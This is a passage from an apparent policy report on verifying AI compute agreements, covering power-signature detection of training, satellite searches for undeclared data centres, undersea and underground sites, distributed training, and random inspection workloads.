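Some rules would let a data centre run models but not train them. To check compliance, the verifier has to know what kind of work the chips are doing as well as how much.

When many chips train a model together, they calculate at high power, exchange updates at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle, because requests arrive irregularly and the software keeps regrouping them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to detect the training cycle in the power draw of a whole site. The method cuts the power record into 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually.

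The method has to follow gradual changes because the pace of real training drifts when chips overheat or network links clog. In one simulation with a drifting pace, a test for a fixed rhythm detected 23% of training runs, while the new method detected all of them. Across every amount of drift tested, the new method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, because the detection rate fell to 33% at one reading a second.

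A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would give an honest site about three false alarms a day. So the researchers also combined the results over a whole day, which cut false alarms to roughly one site in a thousand.

The researchers also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only large variations in the amount of work per training step did much to hide it. The most effective version hid training in 73% of the five-minute periods, but the combined test still detected 87% of such runs within a day. In a small training experiment, this disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result.

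The researchers simulated all the power records, because measurements from whole data centres are proprietary. They based the training half on published measurements, but had no real data to compare with the inference half. Other work with a regular rhythm, such as processing documents in bulk, could set off the alarm. Batteries between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the rhythm, and a data centre might have them for innocent reasons.

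The smallest training run in these tests used 20% of the power that went to AI work. The 5,000 unexplained chips in the accounting example would use about 5%, so the results don't show that the method would find them.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Earlier detectors, which had learned from examples of both training and inference, were right 97% or 98% of the time, but one caught only 43% of training when it was disguised in an unfamiliar way. Kimpson's detector learned only what the declared work looked like and treated everything else as suspicious. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

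An alarm from this detector means that the chip did something undeclared, which may be harmless. The more serious problem is that an operator could slip a little training into the detector's reference recordings. The detector can then classify training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and later run some known training to confirm that it still triggers the alarm.

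Verifiers would also have to record on several days, because a reference recorded in a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Kimpson tested only one small model on one chip. A commercial data centre might run dozens of models, and verifiers would need recordings of every kind of declared work.

### Built-in features and external devices

An AI chip handles every instruction and number in a job, so features inside it could give the most detailed evidence. The basic features already exist. Secure boot stops a chip from starting with unapproved software. Confidential computing protects a job's data while the chip works on it, and can produce a signed report of what software is running. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips log their own activity for inspectors. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of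 any method.

But a verifier can rely on a signed report only if it trusts the chip that signed it. Chinese inspectors might doubt an American-designed chip, as American inspectors might doubt one from Huawei. Inspecting the chip may not resolve these doubts. Cankaya cites researchers who built a hidden flaw into a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust for nuclear inspections, but have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

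The operator also has plenty of time to look for weaknesses and can practise on identical chips in secret. Cankaya and colleagues point out that nobody can repair a flaw in the silicon once the chips are in use. Baker and colleagues warn that states might have to replace insecure chips, which would be very expensive at a site with 100,000 of them.

| Method | What the verifier learns | Main advantage | Main weakness |
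|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chip | Software, model and activity | Most detailed evidence | Both sides must trust the chip and its makers |
| Network taps | Fingerprints of data entering and leaving | Can be added to existing servers | Can't directly reveal work whose results stay inside |
| Power sensors | Energy use and rhythm | Need no cooperation from the chip | Very different jobs can use the same energy |
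| Visits by inspectors | Number of chips, cabling, condition of the equipment | Possible now | No continuous monitoring |

External devices avoid much of the trust problem because their critical parts can be very simple. Inspectors from both sides can examine a glass splitter under a microscope, for example. Operators can fit some of these devices to existing chips, although Baker and colleagues say the strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Power sensors and taps are most useful together, because rerunning computations from the tapped data shows which jobs used the energy.

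### Pilots at Amodo and Lucid Computing

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes the pilot closest to Cankaya's scheme in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. It is combining network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s, and is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and the memory check. Amodo hosted the chip and sensor that Kimpson used, but gives no results from the full pilot.

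Lucid Computing, a startup, is installing its equipment on two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute in Europe. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the system should confirm where the chips are, whether their activity matches the declared jobs, and which model they have loaded. It uses the chips' own security features as well as outside devices. It doesn't copy or keep the full traffic, so this first version can't support the kind of rerun Cankaya describes.

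The institute will try to break the system. It writes the attack plan without showing it to Lucid, and the results will be public even if they are bad. Lucid wants to estimate compute from power use with an error of no more than 10%. At a 100,000-chip site, a 10% error would leave 10,000 chips unexplained. Lucid also wants to detect unauthorised chip moves and excessive network traffic, and to fix every serious security flaw the institute finds. The project will take 18 months and has no results yet.

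Lucid Computing says the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips. It offers other researchers free access to a test site in Sunnyvale, California, if they agree to publish their findings. Its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* describes the site as a single cabinet that is not guaranteed to contain AI chips.

These pilots are a modest start on what an agreement would need. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, Harack (2025) is optimistic that there are "workable approaches" to verification and that investment now would make later agreements cheaper and safer. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they warned that many of the technologies were unbuilt or untested, and that operators could probably get around the technical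 methods until research made substantial progress.

Some of that research has since happened, including the power measurements and the detailed tap design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Protecting a complete system against a government that wants to defeat it is harder. According to Lucid Computing, Amodo's own review of the field rates the security of the rerunning computers, the installation of taps and physical security as "not on track", and attack tests of the rerunning method haven't started. A working system at one cooperative data centre within a few years seems plausible, but it is much harder to predict when one could withstand a hostile state.

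Ansari rates physical inspection of declared sites as ready to use, though it takes a lot of labour. Inspectors could count the chips, look at the cabling and take some equipment away for testing, but between visits they would have to rely on the operator's account of what the chips were computing.

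## Finding large undeclared data centres

Inspectors can count chips and rerun jobs only at sites they know about. To find the others, a watchdog agency would look for buildings that draw a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat, because a data centre turns nearly all its power into heat. Analysts would first list places where a large data centre might be, then screen satellite images for cooling equipment. If a site looked suspicious, they would seek other evidence before asking for an inspection. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check what states have told it and to plan visits, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes.

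### Listing candidate sites

Permits are a good place to start in countries that publish them. Data centres keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and in the United States those generators normally need an air-quality permit. The application lists their number and capacity, and sometimes includes the owner's name and a blueprint. Power contracts are another lead, since grid operators have to plan for large new customers and some announce these customers publicly.

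Equipment orders can point to a buyer with no known site. Baker and colleagues suggest looking beyond AI chips, because data centres contain many other specialised components whose suppliers keep records. Wasil and colleagues would also search customs data for regions that import far more chips than their declared sites need. The agency could also look for regions that use much more electricity than their known industry requires, which might indicate an undeclared data centre. Economists have made a similar comparison, using the gap between China's reported growth and its energy use to argue that the growth figures were exaggerated. Scher and colleagues think states would share electricity data fairly readily, because it is less sensitive than most intelligence.

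Secrecy alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes American projects as "famously secretive" and says developers often work through obscure holding companies for as long as they can, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC. A government could hide a project more thoroughly by issuing no permits and ordering its utilities to falsify their records. Analysts would then have to start with what is visible from above, such as power lines. Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the lines that feed aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much power as a large data centre.

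### What each sensor measures

| Sensor | What it measures | Possible sign of a data centre | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical satellite | Reflected sunlight | Cooling units, rows of generators, a substation | Clouds, darkness and roofs block the view |
| Thermal satellite | Infrared radiation from warm surfaces | A building that stays equally warm day and night | Most images are coarse, and other industry is warm too |
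| Radar satellite | Echoes of microwave pulses | Changes to land and buildings between passes | Shows nothing under a roof or under water |
| Electricity meter | Power use over time | A high load that barely changes | Needs the utility's help, and misses private generators |
| Microphone or seismic sensor | Vibrations in air, water or ground | The hum of transformers, fans and compressors | Has to be near the site |

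Optical images are the most useful of these for a first search. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst can identify the main parts of a large data centre if each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less. Counting the small fans on some cooling units requires pixels smaller than 30 centimetres. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so covering all of China once would cost more than $140 million even at the lowest price. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with ten-metre pixels, which show freshly cleared land and new buildings but not the equipment around them.

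Thermal images could help distinguish data centres from offices and warehouses. Scher and Thiergart expect a data centre to stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, because its chips and cooling run constantly. Until recently, thermal images from satellites were too coarse for this. A pixel from the Landsat-8 satellite covers 10,000 square metres, five times the floor area that 10,000 H100s need. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes images with 3.5-metre pixels, which the Federation of American Scientists thinks would probably show useful detail.

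A radar satellite sends out pulses as it flies and combines their echoes into an image, so it works at night and through cloud. If it later repeats the same path, analysts can overlay the two images to calculate what has changed, a method Carnegie Corporation of New York calls coherent change detection. This makes radar good for revealing construction in places that are usually overcast.

Satellite images don't show the chips inside a building, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that analysts can use them to tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one. The Federation of American Scientists considers optical images poorly suited to finding data centres without prior leads. The search is much easier for an analyst who already has a district or a company name.

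### How Epoch AI maps data centres

Epoch AI's public catalogue is the best working example of such a search. Epoch AI finds most sites through news stories, company announcements, other databases and social media, then uses satellite images to locate them exactly. For example, its researchers read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. They scanned images of the county, noticed a large area of cleared land, and compared the buildings on it with an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. They sometimes find other sites by chance, as when they were looking for a Meta site in Ohio and came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

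Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a substation. The cooling equipment also indicates the size of the site. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on the type of unit and the number and width of its fans. It then calculates:

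power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = power for computing ÷ power per chip, including its share of servers and network

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and used them to estimate a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The flow of cooling water listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure.

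Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI's cooling model gave estimates between 77% and 118% of other available figures, but Epoch AI had used the same data to adjust the model. It expects four out of five estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. With that margin, an estimate of 100 megawatts would mean a true value between about 70 and 140.

Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. Researchers at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model gave an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Amazon's standard data centre is a more serious problem for monitors, because it has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Amazon wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but a covert project could copy the design. Epoch AI expects the design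 to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when workers began clearing the land. By June 2025 the first building was finished, and coloured streaks over some of its fans showed that they were spinning, because satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment. In March 2026 researchers saw water vapour above the first building's cooling towers, but none above a newer building, where a crane was still at work. By August three buildings were running, with an estimated 170 megawatts of computing power and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

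Huawei hadn't hidden any of this. Work began with an official ceremony, and the local government announced when a building passed its final checks. The catalogue is good evidence that a small team can measure large sites it has heard about, but weaker evidence that anyone could find a site that had never been reported publicly.

### From 10,000 chips down to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the visible signs of a data centre change as it shrinks.

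| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where the same equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large commercial buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A few outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

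Ten thousand H100s would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Cooling towers would stand out on a building that small, since in the United States only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have them, compared with 43% of larger ones. A data centre with a tenth as many chips would have the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container and can't be detected from its outward appearance.

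Electricity use also becomes less distinctive as data centres get smaller. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out in a utility's records, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, averaging about 75 megawatts each. At 100 kilowatts, the United States alone has millions of comparable customers. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining power records with satellite images, because a building that looks normal from above may use far more electricity than its appearance suggests.

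The 10-megawatt figure comes mainly from a program that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four sites are too few to locate the limit. A program that could recognise half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The test also gives no evidence about sites between 3.2 megawatts, the size of the largest miss, and 10 megawatts. The perfect score for large sites should also be treated with caution, since even 30 successes out of 30 would be compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 10%. More importantly, the owners of these sites had not tried to hide them. An agency scanning a whole country would also have to rule out ordinary buildings that the program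 wrongly flagged.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But because detection depends on a site's power, more efficient chips could let an undetected site hold more compute. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work AI chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site with chips two years newer than the H100 could hold about 26,000 H100-equivalents. Less efficient chips make the search easier. At the ratio of compute to power that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's site, 10 megawatts would support only about 4,800 H100-equivalents.

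### Disguised and underground sites

An operator could disguise a data centre by putting it inside a power plant, where heavy cables and waste heat are normal, or hide its heat by piping it to a large body of water. Wasil and colleagues include both ideas in their list of evasion methods.

An operator could also hide chips at a site that inspectors already visit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers secret rooms, extra chips among the declared ones, and chips that staff move during an inspection to an area the inspectors won't enter. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the design of data centres to make sure they have no hidden rooms, much as the IAEA checks the design of nuclear facilities. Cameras and searches of outgoing equipment would make it harder to move chips.

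Satellites cannot photograph a data hall that is underground. Intelligence agencies can already detect digging, but Scher and Thiergart warn that their methods may not distinguish a data centre from any other tunnel. Seismic sensors might pick up vibrations from a data centre's compressors and fans. The sensors would have to be placed near the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country. Mounting the machinery on dampers could prevent the sensors from detecting it.

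Such a site could also stay off the public grid. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and note that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. Private generation isn't suspicious in itself, since ordinary AI companies increasingly build their own power plants.

A data centre built underground and off the grid would still have to get rid of its heat. All 130 megawatts of its power would end up as heat, and a gas plant that supplied this power by turning 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity would give off another 195 megawatts. The operator would need a fuel supply, as well as vents, a river or the sea to carry the heat away.

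Gas turbines above ground are easy to count. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines at its Colossus data centre, but by April 2025 photographs from a commissioned flight had shown 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. The photographers already knew exactly where the site was, as the Federation of American Scientists' account makes clear, and the neighbours already had reason to be concerned about it.

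### Undersea sites

Tiny data centres already exist on the seabed. Microsoft ran a sealed capsule with 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates two commercial capsules off Hainan. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a state trying to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents this way would need 75 to 100 capsules, which would cover 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed and draw 150 to 200 megawatts.

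Repairing an underwater data centre would be much harder than powering or cooling it. Submarine cables already carry far more electricity than it would need, and seawater is an excellent coolant. But when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. A technician on land can often fix the fault by replugging a part or cleaning a cable, but an underwater operator would need many spare parts and connections already in place. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a rich state could manage such a project, and only if concealment mattered more to it than cost or speed.

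Once running, the cluster would be hard to detect by its heat. The warming of the water is roughly:

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of water that mixes)

If the cluster released 200 megawatts of heat into the sea across a width of 100 metres, and the heat mixed into the top 10 metres of water, a current of 0.17 metres a second would keep the temperature rise to about 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster, so the rise would be smaller. In a calm lake, 150 megawatts could warm the surface by 0.7°C, or by as much as 2.4°C in summer, when the warm top layer doesn't mix with the water below. A cluster would therefore be harder to hide beside a sheltered lake than by the sea.

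A floating sensor might hear the hum of an undersea cluster's electrical transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away. A country's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from its coast, so the sensor would probably have to be inside them. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply, at 100 or 120 hertz. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the agency would need to send an underwater drone with sonar to confirm the source. An alert navy would notice the drone, and the treaty would have to permit such surveys explicitly.

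Building the cluster would be much harder to conceal. Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 shipyards worldwide could make the pressure hulls, and satellites can watch all of them. About 60 ships lay submarine cables, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can handle heavy power cables. These ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched its transponder off. Later repair visits would give analysts further chances to detect the cluster. But analysts would miss a cable laid before monitoring began, and might mistake a new one for ordinary commercial work.

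Teague and colleagues consider an undersea site much less likely than an underground one or a disguised factory. Trucks can deliver equipment to a factory without attracting attention, and staff can walk in to repair it.

### Watching construction

Data centres on land are easiest to spot during construction. The Federation of American Scientists reports that most take between 18 and 30 months from first plans to operation. During that time, satellites can record land clearing, foundations, steel framing, roofing and the arrival of cooling equipment. Images of the foundations may show how the rows of servers will be laid out. Once the building is finished, images may show little except parked cars and spinning fans.

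Photographs taken during construction can also expose false statements. On 21 April 2025, the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from 3 April showed that workers hadn't finished the foundations, and the steel didn't seem to be nearing completion until August. Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures", but an agency with dated photographs could have asked the company to explain the discrepancy.

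An agency should photograph likely areas regularly and keep the images, even if it has no suspicions yet. If an informant later named a building, analysts could look back at images taken during construction, before the roof hid the interior. The archive would help less if the operator had converted an existing factory, since much of the work would take place indoors. It would also need to begin well before the agreement took effect, because a government could finish a hidden site by then.

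### What a search could rule out

The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's judgements with the time each site would need for training at 40% utilization.

| H100-equivalents at one site | If the owner isn't hiding it | If the owner is hiding it | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A search should find it | Difficult to hide, but possible | 29 days | 7 hours |
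| 10,000 | A search would probably find it | A search can't rule it out | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Easy to miss | A search can't rule it out | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | Looks like any other building | A search can't rule it out | 80 years | 290 days |

A satellite search is therefore a reasonable check on a rule that starts at 10^26 FLOP, because any single undisguised site small enough to be missed would need most of a year or longer to break it. The search would work poorly for the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose, since a site with 1,000 H100s could exceed that in a month.

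The entries for deliberate hiding are the least certain. Koopmanschap and Barten say this subject needs more research, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how well all the methods would work together. They roughly estimate from production figures that a hidden cluster could contain at most on the order of a million chips, which is far too high to be reassuring. Scher and Thiergart consider rogue data centres so hard to find that they recommend tracking the chips instead, though this would miss chips that disappeared before tracking began.

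## Finding training spread over many small sites

A single site with 1,000 H100s would need eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so missing one in a satellite search may not matter much. But a hundred such sites working on the same model could finish in about a month. Researchers have developed ways for distant sites to train a model together over ordinary internet connections, so a monitor also has to look for projects that have no large building.

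### How distributed training works

In ordinary training, all the chips work on a single version of the model and pool their results after every batch of data. This requires exchanging so much data that engineers put the chips in one building with very fast links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years.

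Distributed training makes the exchanges much rarer. The best-known method, DiLoCo, repeats four steps:

1. Every site starts with an identical, complete copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone, often for 100 steps or more.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved and sends that difference to the others.
4. The sites average the differences, apply the result to the model and start again from the same version.

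Sites that exchange updates once every 500 steps, instead of after every step, need about one five-hundredth of the bandwidth, and "DiLoCo: Distributed Low-Communication Training of Language Models" found that this made the model only slightly worse. Sites on different continents trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, by working alone for about 38 minutes at a time and then spending 7 minutes exchanging updates.

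Training separate copies of a model at many sites and averaging them takes more compute overall than training at one site, because the copies drift apart and averaging them wastes some of the work. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, therefore expect large numbers of chips to matter as much as before, even if they no longer have to be in one place.

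Large companies have legitimate reasons to spread training over several sites, since it is hard to get enough electricity at one location. OpenAI used several data centres to train GPT-4.5. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links no faster than those data centres already have. In tests, training continued after whole groups of chips failed, so an inspector might not stop a run by shutting down one site. The method can also combine old and new chips, which would let a covert project add chips made before a register began.

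Volunteers use the same techniques to train models together without a central organiser. Kryś and colleagues call this "decentralised" training, and reserve "distributed" for projects that one organisation coordinates. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, but Epoch AI doubted that volunteers could gather enough chips to catch up this decade. A covert project that already had the chips would not need to gather them.

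### The challenge to compute thresholds

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated training spread over many small sites and concluded that developers could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold on hardware too dispersed to monitor, though at a higher cost. The simulation extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and Rahman considers its exact figures very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. But a group that trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet got better results than several of the simulation's assumptions implied.

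Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose draft treaty contains the 16-chip registration limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the institute added its memory limit because of this research.

Ansari warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the computing and network traffic at each site as indistinguishable from non-AI work. But the chips still need electricity, and power companies already measure how much each customer uses.

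### The electricity use of a 16-chip site

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether American power companies could find sites with as few as 16 H100s. Sixteen chips and their servers draw about 16 kilowatts, and cooling brings the total to about 26. An average American household uses 1.2 kilowatts, so the site needs as much electricity as about twenty households, day and night. With the newest servers, it would still need 15 to 18 kilowatts.

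A house with this equipment would stand out on its meter, and would probably need a second air conditioner running all year. Commercial buildings offer better cover, since about 943,000 of the 5.9 million in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average. To tell a covert site from these, an analyst can look at how steady its demand is:

load factor = average power ÷ peak power

A shop that draws 50 kilowatts for twelve hours and nothing overnight averages 25 kilowatts, half its peak, so its load factor is 0.5, which is typical for a business. A training site that runs continuously has a load factor close to 1. An operator could run the chips for only half the day to look more like a shop, but would then need twice as many chips to finish on time.

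Parshall examined records from 796 buildings that used at least 50 kilowatts on average. Only six of them, or 0.8%, had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share applied to all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,000 to check. The estimate is very rough, because most of the 796 were university or public buildings, and all of them used far more power than a 16-chip site would. The data to improve it largely exist, since about 85% of American commercial meters can already record use hourly or every 15 minutes.

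An operator might bypass the meter and steal the power. To find stolen power, a utility can compare the electricity entering a feeder, the line that supplies a neighbourhood, with what its customers' meters record:

unmetered use = power entering the feeder − total on customers' meters − losses in the wires

This comparison is called an energy balance. Parshall tried it with data from the California Institute of Technology campus, where switching on a 26-kilowatt load would have produced a jump five to seven times the size of the usual fluctuations. But about once a day, ordinary equipment caused a jump of 19 to 24 kilowatts, which would be easy to mistake for a covert site. A site that was already running when the measurements began could also be mistaken for losses in the wires. Parshall has not tested the method on a public feeder, which may have more than a thousand customers.

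Utilities could also look for the regular rhythm of training that Kimpson and colleagues detected in simulated data-centre power records. Parshall could sometimes detect this rhythm further up the grid, depending on how the site was wired. But false alarms would be a serious problem for a national search. The United States has about 200,000 feeders, so one a day on each would total about six million a month.

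### Cannabis farms and cryptocurrency mines

Power companies have found hidden loads of this size before. In Sacramento, California, the utility gave police lists of customers who used unusual amounts of electricity and might be growing cannabis. According to court filings, by 2023 it was listing anyone who used more than 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month, an average of 3.8 kilowatts. A 16-chip site uses about seven times as much power. A utility in Chelan County, Washington, watched for sustained jumps in use and had found 28 unauthorised cryptocurrency operations by March 2018.

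The closest precedent is in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that there were some 4,000 of these farms, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The province's utility, BC Hydro, was catching perhaps a tenth of them each year before it installed smart meters. It eventually also compared power flows at about 9,000 points on the grid. BC Hydro credits the programme with cutting theft by more than 80%. Smart meters probably account for most of the drop, because theft was already falling before these comparisons began.

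China's experience with cryptocurrency mining is less encouraging. The government banned mining in 2021 and ordered officials to look for abnormal electricity use. China's recorded share of worldwide Bitcoin mining fell almost to zero in August but was back at 22% in September, apparently because miners had gone underground. The government had missed many hidden computers, even though the grid was state-owned and it strongly wanted to find them.

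Most of the hidden loads in these cases involved stolen power or a business paying household rates, so the utility was losing money and had a reason to investigate. It would not have that reason if a covert AI project paid the commercial rate, and would probably search only if a regulator told it to. Parshall says that an AI model produced the study's appendices, which contain the campus tests and most details of these cases, so the appendices need more checking than the main text.

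### Random inspections

The hardest sites to find would share a meter with a larger business. A site with 16 chips uses about 26 kilowatts, which may not be noticeable at a factory that uses 500. Parshall assumes that a covert site can hide behind any customer using at least five times as much power, which is about 130 kilowatts for a site this size. Roughly 235,000 places in the United States use that much. Meter records can't show which of them have a covert site, so inspectors would have to choose places at random and visit them.

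Suppose there are k covert sites among N possible hosts, and inspectors visit a fraction f of the hosts. Each covert site has a probability of 1 − f of escaping a visit. The project stays hidden only if all k sites escape, and the probability of that is about (1 − f)^k. Therefore:

chance of finding at least one site = 1 − (1 − f)^k

For a 95% chance, the fraction that inspectors have to visit is:

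f = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

Parshall calculates that finishing a training run of 10^26 FLOP within two years would take 131 sites with 16 chips each. Inspectors would then need to visit 2.26% of the 235,000 hosts, or about 5,300 visits over two years (2,650 a year). For comparison, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace-safety rules, makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

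The table gives the number of visits per year for other run and site sizes. The numbers of possible hosts for the larger sites follow from Parshall's visit counts.

| Chips per site | Possible hosts | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 235,000 | 13 sites, 24,100 visits | 131 sites, 2,650 visits | 1,313 sites, 270 visits |
| 128 | about 21,000 | 2 sites, 8,200 visits | 18 sites, 1,630 visits | 174 sites, 180 visits |
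| 2,048 | about 700 | 1 site, 330 visits | 1 site, 330 visits | 12 sites, 80 visits |

When there are many covert sites, inspectors need roughly 3 × N ÷ k visits, where N is the number of possible hosts and k is the number of covert sites. Using smaller sites increases N, because more businesses are large enough to hide each one, but it also increases k. Going from 128 chips per site to 16 gives a 10^26 FLOP project about eleven times as many possible hosts but requires seven times as many sites, so the number of visits rises only by a factor of about 1.6. MIRI's memory limit would force the project to use 298 sites instead of 131, which would cut the visits to about 1,170 a year.

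Finishing faster doesn't help the operator much either. A one-year run needs about twice as many sites as a two-year run, so inspectors need half as many visits. They also have half the time, so their yearly workload stays the same. They may even find a site well before the run ends. With 131 sites and 2,650 visits a year, they have about a 77% chance of finding one in the first year.

Random visits are much less effective at finding smaller training runs. Finding a project that needs only 13 sites for 10^25 FLOP would require about 24,000 visits a year, most of the number OSHA makes nationwide. MIRI's draft treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP, which two sites could reach within two years by using 8-bit arithmetic. By the same formula, finding them would require about 91,000 visits a year, three times OSHA's total. Random inspections could therefore support a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but they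 are impractical for MIRI's limit of 10^24.

Every extra site also adds people who might reveal the project. Parshall expects each site to need a technician's visit about once a year, so one or two people could maintain 131 sites. Finding 131 willing hosts would be harder, and electricians or building staff might notice the equipment. But one company with many branches could host them all and would need to tell only a few managers about the project.

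MIRI thinks a training project spread over many small sites is highly unlikely to stay secret, partly because it expects the project to need tens of thousands of them. Parshall calculates that a 10^27 FLOP run would need that many sites under the memory limit, but a 10^26 FLOP run would need only a few hundred.

### What the inspection numbers assume

The counts in the table hold only if inspectors detect every covert site they visit. If they overlook half of the covert sites they visit, the chance of success falls to 1 − (1 − f/2)^k, and they need about twice as many visits. They may need even more, because a site that one inspector misses may also be hard for the next one to detect.

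The table also assumes that meter records expose any site behind a customer less than five times its size. Parshall tested a simple rule that flags any customer whose monthly use rises by at least 20% and stays up for six months. It missed between 17% and 26% of the covert sites added to real meter records. If inspectors had to search for the missed sites at random too, they would need about 1.9 times as many visits for 16-chip sites. If visits also succeeded only half the time, the workload for a 10^26 FLOP run would rise from 2,650 visits a year to about 10,000. For a 10^25 FLOP run, it would exceed 90,000.

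Inspectors would also need to know roughly how large the covert sites were, so they could choose from the right group of hosts. Parshall estimates that if they had to cover every size at once, a 10^26 FLOP run would require about 6,700 visits a year, even if no visit failed.

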